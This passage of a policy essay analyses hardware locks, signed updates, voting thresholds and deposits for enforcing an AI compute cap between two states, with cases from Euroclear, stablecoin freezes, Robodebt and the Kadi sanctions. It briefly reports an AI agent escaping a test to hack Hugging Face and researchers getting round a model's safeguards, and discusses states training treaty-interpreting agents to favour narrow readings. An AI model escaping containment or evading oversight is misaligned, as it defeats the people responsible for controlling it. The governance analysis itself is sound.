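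Aarne and Petrie would make these revisions through the guarantee processor's regular signed updates. The chip locks without them. Each update would be valid for perhaps one month at first, while engineers are still finding faults, and for three months later on. The expiry date prevents A from agreeing to stricter rules and then never installing them.

If A and B failed to agree on the next update before the current one expired, all their chips would stop on the same day, including those in hospitals and banks. Aarne and Petrie would therefore allow some of the parties that sign updates to extend the current one. A could abuse this by agreeing to a stricter update and secretly signing an extension of the old one for some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. To guard against this, an extension could require several signatures. B could also require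 proof from A's chips of which rules they are running, although A might claim to have lost some of the chips. A third safeguard would be to keep each signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions.

Chips with expired rules could instead fall back on a restrictive baseline ruleset. It would allow any computation on a small enough cluster, and could permanently allow the use of models that the parties had already found safe. Hospitals could keep working during a dispute while large training runs stopped. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because no later update could take away the uses it allows, but they warn that it would be very hard to build into early versions.

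Another option is to let updates loosen the rules but never tighten them. The simplest way is to drop the expiry dates, since owners would then install an update only if it gave them more freedom. This would protect them from abusive new restrictions, but nobody could force them to fix a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie think this might suit a world that had just suffered a serious AI accident. Governments could start by banning all large computations on the new chips, then permit each type as it was shown to be safe. A loosen-only design wouldn't suit the cap between A and B, which has to fall over time.

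The choice between these options affects the negotiations, because it determines who can afford to wait:

| Default when talks fail | What the chips do | Who can afford to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | They stop all work | The side that needs its chips less, or has secretly unlocked some |
| Extension | They continue under the old rules | The side that benefits from the gap in those rules |
| Baseline ruleset | They allow small or approved work but no large training runs | The side that is happy with its present position |
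| Rules that may only loosen | They keep the old rules until the owner accepts looser ones | Any owner who dislikes a stricter rule |

In the dispute over practice material, A benefits from the gap in the agreement and would welcome an extension. A's 100,000 chips would need 69 days for the practice material and the training together, so A could finish the disputed model during a three-month extension, while negotiations continued. A one-month extension would be too short, and if the chips then reverted to the baseline ruleset, A would have a reason to settle.

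### A duty to build in a stop

Some mistakes need to be stopped before the program's next update. Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to have a mechanism for safe termination or interruption. Its other requirements include access controls and an archive of the code and transactions, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

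The European Commission has proposed deleting the article as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supports the deletion and calls the provision impracticable. On a public blockchain, nobody can stop a program unless its author gave someone that power, and many users chose a blockchain so that nobody would have it. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The package was not yet law then, so the duty still applied.

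Even if it survives, Article 36 won't cover a deposit between governments, but A and B could adopt the idea. If a stop returned A's gold, A would try to trigger one before it cheated. A stop should therefore freeze the gold where it is, which would give the parties time to act, as the four-week delay in The DAO's code did for Ethereum's users. Stopping the enforcement program on a chip is more dangerous, because it could leave the chip free to run anything. If that program is stopped, the chip should fall back to the baseline ruleset, or lock if it has none.

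### AI agents that interpret the treaty

People can apply vague terms to cases that nobody foresaw, and AI systems may be able to too. Gans mentions a proposal by the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett for "self-driving contracts", in which the parties state their goals and an AI system fills the gaps as it learns more about their circumstances.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies a related idea to states. It proposes that states build their AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, to follow instructions loyally but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse an official's order to start a training run that the treaty forbids. The method extends existing practice, since developers already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military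 model as trained on material that includes the laws of war.

A chip's ruleset can only count operations, whereas an agent could consider why A and B had set the cap and recognise a loophole that no programmer had anticipated. According to the article, this could make commitments credible without intrusive monitoring of everything a state tells its agents to do, but only if technical, legal and political problems that are still open can be solved.

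One of these problems is that honest readers can disagree about what a treaty means. The article considers having agents apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires good-faith interpretation according to the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in context and in light of its purpose. In 2020, the ordinary meaning of "training" probably didn't include producing practice problems. But the purpose of the cap was to limit how powerful a model A could build, and the practice problems make the model more powerful. A's agent could give more weight to the wording and B's to the purpose, and both could defend their answers.

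Such disagreements could be frequent. If the two sides' agents agreed on 98% of cases and made 10,000 decisions a day that involved the treaty, they would disagree on 200 of them. A would also have a reason to train its agents to prefer narrow readings, and B might find this hard to distinguish from an honest difference of opinion. Using the same model on both sides would remove most of the disagreements, but every agent would then make the same mistakes. A could also give the forbidden work to people, or to an agent without the restriction, so B would still need to inspect A's data centres.

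The article also suggests writing special rules of interpretation into the treaty and setting up a tribunal to settle disputes. Before signing, A and B could test their agents on several hundred invented cases and rewrite the terms that produced the most disagreement. In later disputes, the agents would refuse the disputed action until the tribunal had ruled. The tribunal should publish its reasons, since vague terms work in ordinary contracts, Sklaroff argues, only because courts interpret them consistently. Once it had ruled that practice material counts towards the cap, every agent could apply the ruling to the next method of the same kind.

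## Who controls the mechanism?

A tribunal might rule that practice material counts towards the cap, but A's chips would keep applying the old rule until someone wrote an update, the authorised governments signed it and A's operators installed it. Any of them could refuse or delay, and some could change the rule in the process. A deposit has the same weakness, because only its holder can send it.

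### Six points of control

| Who | What they could do to the others | What would limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Hide a command that stops rivals' chips or frees its own side's chips from the rules | An open design that rivals can inspect |
| Factory | Build some chips differently from the agreed design and send them to a chosen customer | Inspectors on the production line and tests elsewhere |
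| Holder of a signing key | Refuse to sign until rivals' rules expire or, with enough other holders, impose a rule on them | The number of signatures a change needs |
| Custodian | Refuse to pay out, return the deposit too early, or obey its own government instead of the agreement | Dividing the deposit among several countries |
| Operator of the ledger | Leave out a payment or, with enough other operators, rewrite the balances | Many independent operators |
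| Author of updates | Slip in a flaw that only its own side knows about, or stop every chip by mistake | Signers who check the code and try it on a few chips first |

A skilled designer can hide a weakness where reviewers will miss it. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. A company that issues updates can also do great harm by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many used by airlines and hospitals.

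To watch the factories, Aarne and Petrie would station a representative of each bloc on site, send chips from each production line to randomly chosen test centres, and closely examine about one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999^1,000), rising to over 99% with 5,000 altered devices. A would need about 100,000 to break the cap in 29 days, so the inspectors would almost certainly catch it. But a thief might need only one altered device to copy a powerful model out of a data centre, and the sample would miss that device 999 times in 1,000.

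### How many votes should a rule need?

Suppose the chips accept a new rule only if it has k of n possible votes. A party with v votes that refuses to sign leaves n − v votes for everyone else. It can therefore block the rule only if n − v is less than k, which is the same as

v > n − k

If a rule needs 7 of 10 votes, a party must hold 4 to block it. With 3 votes it can refuse, and the other 7 will pass the rule anyway. (Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as n − k, which is one vote too few.)

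Now suppose that A and B have three votes each and four neutral states have one each.

| Votes a rule needs | Votes that can block it | Can A block it alone? | Can one neutral state block it? | Who could pass a rule against A's wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | No | No | B and any three neutral states |
| 7 | 4 | No | No | B and all four neutral states |
| 8 | 3 | Yes | No | Nobody |
| 10 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Nobody |

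A has reason to fear the first two rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that a controlling majority could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, perhaps over an unrelated political quarrel or to make the leading developer share its technology. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. A majority rule could still appeal to a state that can't tell whether it will end up ahead or behind, because the others could use it to restrain whoever pulls ahead.

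Unanimity protects every signer, but it makes the rules only as strict as the least cautious signer will accept. Adding signers slows agreement and raises the chance that one of them is very relaxed about risk. If ten states each had an independent 90% chance of signing a useful update, all ten would sign only 35% of the time, while at least eight would sign 93% of the time. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act as a bloc with a single collective signature, which would give them a say without adding dozens of vetoes.

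The choice of k also affects security. If an update needs seven of ten keys, a thief has to steal seven to forge one, and a saboteur has to destroy four to block all future updates. If an update needs all ten, forgery is harder, but losing one key stops every update.

### Withholding a signature

A refusal to sign does more damage when the current rules are about to expire. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the mechanism could then shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign, just as it could by withholding licences.

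How well an extension of the old rules protects against the threat of a shutdown depends on how many signatures it needs. If two of three states must sign, no single state can shut the others down. Any two could still threaten the third by refusing to sign, but they would lose the use of their own chips too unless they had found a way around the lock. If one signature is enough, the chips shut down only if all three states refuse, but any one of them could secretly extend a rule it had agreed to replace.

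Licences for individual chips involve a similar choice. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that it would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect A from B, but A could also license its own chips after breaking the cap. The arrangement would work against a smuggler or a terrorist group, but not against a state that signs licences.

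### Components built by rivals

Fitting each device with one guarantee processor from each bloc amounts to a 2-of-2 vote in hardware. Aarne and Petrie point out that countries outside both blocs could trust such a device too, as long as the two blocs didn't collude.

But a 2-of-2 vote also gives each bloc a veto. If B hid a trigger in its processor that made it give wrong answers on command, B could stop the outputs from matching and so lock A's devices. A third processor and a 2-of-3 rule would prevent this, if A and B could find a third manufacturer they both trusted.

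Each bloc could instead build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want the other's enclosures to be as strong as possible. Aarne and Petrie think this is promising for enclosures but not for guarantee processors, because B could hide a flaw in the licensing function and use it to restrict A's chips.

### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers and reduced its performance to satisfy American export rules. The US government halted sales in April 2025 and said in July that they could resume. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had back doors, and asked for supporting documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as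 mature.

Nvidia denied that anyone could control its chips remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not" have such features, because hackers would eventually find and use any built-in control. His example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s for encrypting phone calls. The government would have kept copies of the keys, and researchers soon found flaws in the design. Reber distinguished a built-in switch from optional software that lets owners find or erase a lost phone.

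The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a back door, but Nvidia could not prove there wasn't one, because the chip has tens of billions of transistors and the company keeps its design secret. Within weeks, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it. The security concern may have been partly a pretext, since China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

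Reber's argument is strongest against a secret switch that one company or government controls, and weaker against an open design that needs signatures from several rivals, although thieves would still try to steal the keys. The dispute also suggests that B would not accept a lock just because its designer said it was safe. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require tracking software from some foreign cloud providers will make such suspicions harder to ease, because those customers can no longer choose whether to use it.

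### The Russian reserves at Euroclear

Russia's central bank kept its reserves at Euroclear as ordinary savings, not as security for a promise. When EU governments banned transactions with the central bank in 2022, Euroclear had to comply because it is a Belgian company. At the end of September 2026, Euroclear held €204 billion of Russian assets under sanctions, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (*Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов*, 2026).

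Russia still owns the assets. Many of the bonds have matured into cash, which Euroclear invests. Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) puts the income at €3.6 billion so far in 2026, 6% less than in the same period of 2025. EU governments decided in 2024 to take nearly all the profit for Ukraine.

They have also changed the voting rule. At first the freeze needed unanimous renewal every six months, so any one of the 27 governments could have released the money. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite under an emergency power that needs only a qualified majority, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. Days later, its leaders failed to agree on using the money itself to fund a loan to Ukraine. Belgium feared it would have to cover the loss if Russia won in court. The EU borrowed €90 billion on the financial markets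 instead.

Seizure of the Russian assets is still under discussion. *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that ministers revived the idea in a letter in August but accepted that no member state should bear undue financial risk. In November Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned that no amount of capital would let the company withstand a confiscation, because Russian funds make up more than 80% of its balance sheet. Its shareholders, including the Belgian state, would have to help first, according to Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026).

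Russia's central bank is fighting the freeze in court. In September it challenged an EU regulation that prevents it from recovering €200 billion from Euroclear, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). In November it asked a Brussels court to have documents seized at Euroclear's headquarters. Its lawyers allege that the EU amended a regulation over the summer to suit Euroclear (The Brussels Times, *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents*, 2026).

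Throughout the dispute, the governments with power over Euroclear have made the important decisions. A and B would face the same risk wherever they kept their gold, since any host country can change its laws. They could reduce this risk by dividing the gold among custodians in four countries, so that one government could seize only $5.55 billion of A's $22.2 billion. But if A cheated, one custodian might refuse to hand over its quarter. A would have to deposit $29.6 billion to ensure that it still lost $22.2 billion from the other three.

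### Freezing stablecoins

A and B could keep their deposits in a smart contract instead of with a custodian. If the deposits were in stablecoins, which companies issue and promise to redeem for ordinary money, the issuer would still have control. The program behind Tether's USDT, the largest stablecoin, checks a list of blocked accounts before each transfer. Tether can add any account to the list, including one that belongs to a smart contract. The computers running the blockchain then reject every USDT payment from that account. Tether can also destroy the frozen coins and issue new ones to someone else.

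Tether uses this power often. It said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its coins over links to crime, most of it since 2023. Circle, which issues the second-largest stablecoin, generally waits for a court order or a sanctions listing. The analytics firm AMLBot found that Tether froze $3.3 billion from 2023 to 2025, while Circle froze only $109 million. In March 2025 Tether blocked about $28 million at Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange under sanctions, and Garantex suspended its services the same day.

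Tether requires more than one signature to freeze an account, which limits what a rogue employee can do but also delays the freeze. AMLBot found in 2025 that owners had moved about $78 million out of their accounts between the first signature and the last.

Governments can direct this power too. The GENIUS Act, an American law enacted in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze or destroy coins when they receive a lawful order. If A were the United States, it could order an American issuer to freeze B's deposit, regardless of the smart contract's terms.

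### Who would decide under the draft treaty?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that specifies who would decide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the cap between A and B, and monitor those above 10^22.

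An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus, so either country could block a proposal. A technical body would track chips, keep a list of permitted training methods and propose new limits. Each government could veto the body's decisions. The council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years and could recall them. In an emergency the Director-General could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

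Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country could therefore block the other's runs from starting, even harmless ones, unless the technical body had granted an exemption. Once a run had started, the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. But read literally, the draft would let the United States veto a pause in its own run, because the American veto covers all the technical body's decisions.

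Other countries could join, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions need only a majority, and ten members are a quorum. At a meeting of ten, six governments could therefore change a limit even if the United States and China both voted against it.

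The two drafts also treat silence differently. In the 15-member draft, a training run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. In the two-member draft, a run can't start until both inspectors have signed, so a slow or obstructive inspector has far more power than under the 15-member draft.

### The American shutdown bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than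 $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the department could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. A company that defied a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, or at most $580 million over a 29-day training run. That is far less than the $10 billion gain in the earlier example, though a government can also compel a company on its own territory in other ways.

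The bill followed an incident in which an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others and incidents that occur during structured tests. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Its Commerce Department already restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, barring foreign nationals from using them after researchers found a way around the safeguards on one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill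 switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions later that month.

The bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ends in January. Senator John Kennedy planned a separate bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote.

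A law like this would help A keep to the cap by letting its government stop a company that went over the limit. It would not reassure B, because A's government could choose not to use the switch.

### Is shared control a singleton in disguise?

A critic could argue that whoever holds the keys to a global lock on advanced chips would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If every advanced chip ran only what the keyholders allowed, and economies and armies came to depend on those chips, the keyholders could stop anyone from challenging them. Dividing the keys among several states would not answer this objection, since Bostrom counts even a democratic world republic as a singleton.

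Defenders of shared control can reply that a power to veto differs from a power to command. If every change needs both signatures, B can stop A from training a model, but it can't make A train one, pay a tax or send troops anywhere. When A and B disagree, the existing rules stay in place, whereas a singleton could act against an unwilling member.

How much this difference protects A depends on what happens when B refuses to sign. If the refusal prevents only one training run worth $10 billion to A, A will give up at most $10 billion to get the signature. But if all of A's chips stop, at a cost of perhaps $1 billion a day, A may have to accept almost any demand, and B's veto works much like a command. Aarne and Petrie consider letting every major power veto all AI development, on the view that something so dangerous should have everyone's consent. They think this would be more feasible if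 the veto covered only research chips, not those that run existing services.

The reply is much weaker for a country outside the arrangement. Under the two-member draft treaty, the United States and China could together tighten the limits for every other member. Countries that refused to join could not own large clusters of AI chips. The council would look much like a singleton to these countries, at least on AI. A collective signature for smaller states would give them their own veto but cause more deadlock.

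A veto can also preserve a rule that has outlived its purpose. Scher and colleagues want their ban to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. The council needs consensus to lift the ban, so either government could keep it in place even after safe development becomes possible. If the ban had an expiry date, either government could instead end it too early by refusing to renew it.

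Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers in their draft, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company builds superintelligence, they expect one to ten people to control it, with little public oversight. This argument is strong for readers who agree that superintelligence may arrive soon. Readers who think it is far off would have to accept the council's powers now to avert a distant danger.

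The clearest remaining difference from a singleton is that A or B could leave by making unlocked chips again, and the other could only respond. If A and B agreed to use force against any factory that made such chips, including their own, neither could leave without a fight, and the critic would be largely right.

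## What hearing and appeal are owed when sanctions run automatically?

Suppose the chips in one of A's data centres stop because their guarantee processors have misclassified a weather simulation as a forbidden training run. A hospital that rents some of the chips can no longer run the program that reads its scans. A's operators had no chance to explain the simulation before the shutdown, and the people who can restart the chips work for an agency in another country.

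Due process is the legal term for the protections people should have when a government takes something from them. It usually has five parts: notice of what the government intends to do, the reasons for it, a hearing at which the person can present evidence and question witnesses, an impartial judge, and a remedy if the decision was wrong.

If the penalty comes first, the notice only describes what has already happened. The reasons may be missing if the programmers didn't make the system record them. No judge takes part until there is a hearing, which happens only if the person asks for one. At that hearing, the person usually has to show that the machine was wrong, whereas in a hearing before the penalty the government would have had to prove its case. Someone who did nothing wrong is left with only the remedy for protection, and it may arrive years late.

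American courts sometimes let officials act first and hold the full hearing later. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must hold a hearing before they stop welfare payments, because the recipient might have nothing else to live on. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), it let officials stop disability benefits before the full hearing, partly because a recipient who won would get the missing payments back.

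The Mathews case also produced a test for deciding how much procedure someone is owed. Let L be the harm of a wrong decision, r the amount by which an extra procedure lowers the chance of a wrong decision, and c its cost. The procedure is worth having if rL > c. If a $2 million hearing cut the chance of wrongly taking A's $22.2 billion deposit by one percentage point, it would save $222 million on average, so A should get the hearing.

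The test works badly for the hospital, for a reason the legal scholar Danielle Citron gives in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Finding out how a program reached its answer is expensive the first time, but it benefits everyone affected by the same fault. If an expert charges $1 million to examine the code, and the fault has cost 10,000 people $500 each, no single claim justifies the fee, but together the claims total $5 million.

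### How rules change when they become code

Programmers who turn a law into code often change it by accident. In Citron's main example, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. The state took two years to correct this rule. The system also made staff enter whether an applicant for food stamps was a "beggar", though neither federal nor state policy required this.

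The programmers had in effect made new policy without the authority to do so and without giving the public a chance to comment. Applicants couldn't easily find the cause of a wrong decision, because the system kept no record of the facts and rules used to make it.

Colorado's staff reviewed the program's decisions and still approved hundreds of thousands that were wrong. Citron attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. The officials who hear appeals may have the same bias. She recommends training them to recognise it and making them explain in detail why they relied on the computer. She would also require every system to keep an audit trail, a record of each fact and rule it used. People should make the decisions that depend on extenuating circumstances.

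Programmers would also have to translate the cap into code. The treaty might say only that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations, leaving them to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. If it counts half as much, A can do twice as many 8-bit operations. A and B could reduce surprises by publishing the code before it takes effect and testing it on past training runs, so that operators can object while their chips still work.

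### Robodebt

Australia pays social security benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on the person's earnings in that fortnight. From July 2015, a government scheme later known as Robodebt compared these payments with tax records, which gave only a year's income. The system often divided this by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the average every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second half, when they claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaged over the year, that is A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150, the program would calculate an overpayment of A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. It would claim a debt of A$2,275 when the student owed nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an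 expert who reported to the official inquiry, notes that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

People who disputed a debt had to find payslips, some of them years old. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*. It collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each.

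Some people appealed and won. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government neither challenged the rulings nor applied them to anyone else, and the tribunal didn't publish them. The appeals corrected individual cases, but the same fault kept producing new ones.

The scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept basing debts on averages alone until November 2019, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That month the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. It later promised to withdraw the averaged debts and refund the money. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court judge called the scheme "a massive failure of public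 administration" and approved a further A$112 million to settle a class action.

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). In a sealed chapter, it recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. The Commission made 57 recommendations, including one to create a body to monitor automated decisions across the government (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

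Evidence from the inquiry also reopened the class action. In June 2026 the court set aside the 2021 settlement and approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had collected. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government expects to pay the compensation before the end of 2026, which for some people will be eleven years after the scheme began. Some of those affected had gone without food, and some had died by suicide.

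### Michigan's accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency automated fraud accusations as well as debt claims. From October 2013, its program, MiDAS, checked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It then sent questions to the claimants' online accounts, which many no longer checked because they had found work. If a claimant didn't reply in time, the program could treat that as fraud and impose a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

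The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A later review covered more than 62,000 people who had not appealed and reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% (WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017)).

Many of the people whose fraud determinations were reversed may still have received too much money, though without lying to get it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed only 5% of reversals to the absence of any overpayment. The program could detect a mismatch between two records but couldn't tell whether it came from a mistake or fraud.

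Appealing helped those who managed to do it, as officials upheld the fraud accusation in only 8% of appeals. But Michigan's auditor found that the unemployment agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them followed in January 2024. The money could not undo all the harm. A lawyer for the claimants told Michigan Public (2017) that some people had lost their homes or pleaded guilty to crimes they hadn't committed.

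### Sanctions decided above the state

In October 2001 a committee of the United Nations Security Council added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with Al-Qaida. All UN members then had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by copying his name into a regulation. A person who disputes a penalty from their own government can go to its courts, but the UN had no court where Kadi could dispute his listing.

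On 3 September 2008 the EU's highest court annulled that regulation as far as it applied to Kadi. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the court claimed the power to review EU measures even when they carry out a Security Council resolution. The EU had never told Kadi what the evidence was. The court found that the right to be heard was "patently not respected" (quoted in Statewatch, 2012).

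The judges did not require a warning before a freeze, since a suspect could then move the money, but they required the authorities to give their reasons as soon as possible afterwards. They also kept Kadi's freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and renewed the freeze. A lower EU court annulled the renewed freeze in 2010, and the UN removed Kadi from the list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him. The highest court ruled for Kadi again in 2013. It allowed authorities to show judges secret evidence, but if the authorities refused, the judges would rely only on the material already disclosed.

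The Security Council responded to such criticism in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to leave the list. The post was originally to last 18 months, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2011), but the Council has extended it repeatedly. At first the Ombudsperson could only inform the committee. Since 2011, a reversed vote has also been used to end sanctions. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless every committee member agrees to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Council.

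The UN Office of the Ombudsperson reviews requests for removal from the sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State, the only list it covers. Of the first 100 requests to go through the whole process, 70 succeeded, according to the office's *26th biannual report*. This shows that a review with no power to issue orders can get many people off the list if its recommendations take effect by default, though governments can still overrule the Ombudsperson. It doesn't show that 70% of the list was wrong, because people with good cases are more likely to apply.

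### Who is owed a hearing?

A's government signed the agreement and could have bargained for any appeal it wanted. It can insist on the procedure in the text, but it can hardly complain that the chips stop before a hearing if it agreed to that. However, A agreed to lose its deposit only for breaking the cap, not because of a faulty meter.

The hospital did not sign the agreement, and neither did the firms that rent chips in the same building or their customers, some of whom may live in countries with no say in the rules. The Kadi judgment counts against any claim by a government that it consents for its people whenever it signs a treaty. EU governments had a duty to the UN to freeze Kadi's money, and the court still held that he was entitled to a hearing.

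Winning in a court in A might not help the hospital, since A's government can't restart the chips if restarting them also requires B's signature. The agreement would therefore have to let users complain directly to the body that controls the lock. One data centre may serve a million people, so a single advocate could act for all of them, as one class action did for Robodebt's victims. This arrangement would also solve the problem of cost that Citron raises, because the code would only have to be examined once for everyone.

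The people the cap protects have not signed the agreement either. If a forbidden system caused a catastrophe, its victims would never get a hearing. Protecting them is a reason to stop the chips before holding a hearing, but only when waiting would endanger them.

### The value of being able to disobey

An appeal can correct a misapplied rule, but sometimes the rule itself is wrong. In December 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up a bus seat to a white passenger in Montgomery, Alabama, and the police arrested her. The boycott that followed helped end segregation on the city's buses. If a machine had kept Parks out of the seat, there would have been no refusal or arrest for people to rally around. Breaking a rule can also be right in an emergency that the rule's writers didn't foresee, as when a driver speeds to reach a hospital.

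Rules about AI could also be unjust or out of date. If several states used the ruleset to hold back a kind of model that mainly state A needs, A's researchers might want to train one openly and accept the punishment, which would force the other states to defend the rule in public. A hardware lock would prevent them from training it. Aarne and Petrie point out that verification leaves users more freedom than a lock does, because a chip's user always knows what a proof would disclose and can refuse an unlawful demand. They would also keep locks off people's personal devices.

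Defenders of locks can reply that societies can tolerate disobedience when one person's breach does limited harm and a court can deal with it afterwards. Few people think a missile officer should be able to launch without a code as a protest. If a forbidden training run could produce a system nobody can control, or give one state a decisive strategic advantage, there might be no court left to deal with the breach.

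This reply is convincing only for breaches that do their damage before anyone can respond. Aarne and Petrie consider the case in which each side learns of a violation almost at once. A cheat would then have to gain a decisive advantage within perhaps hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. Faster AI development could make it more plausible. The argument therefore supports the compromise of locking only the largest training runs. For smaller breaches, a person could still choose to break the rule and risk a penalty.

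### When the appeal takes longer than the training run

A 60-day run on A's 100,000 chips would reach about twice the cap. Suppose an alarm goes off on day 10, A appeals, and the appeal suspends every penalty for 90 days. A finishes the model on day 60 and loses the appeal on day 100. The penalty comes 40 days too late to stop the run, and a dishonest A would appeal every time.

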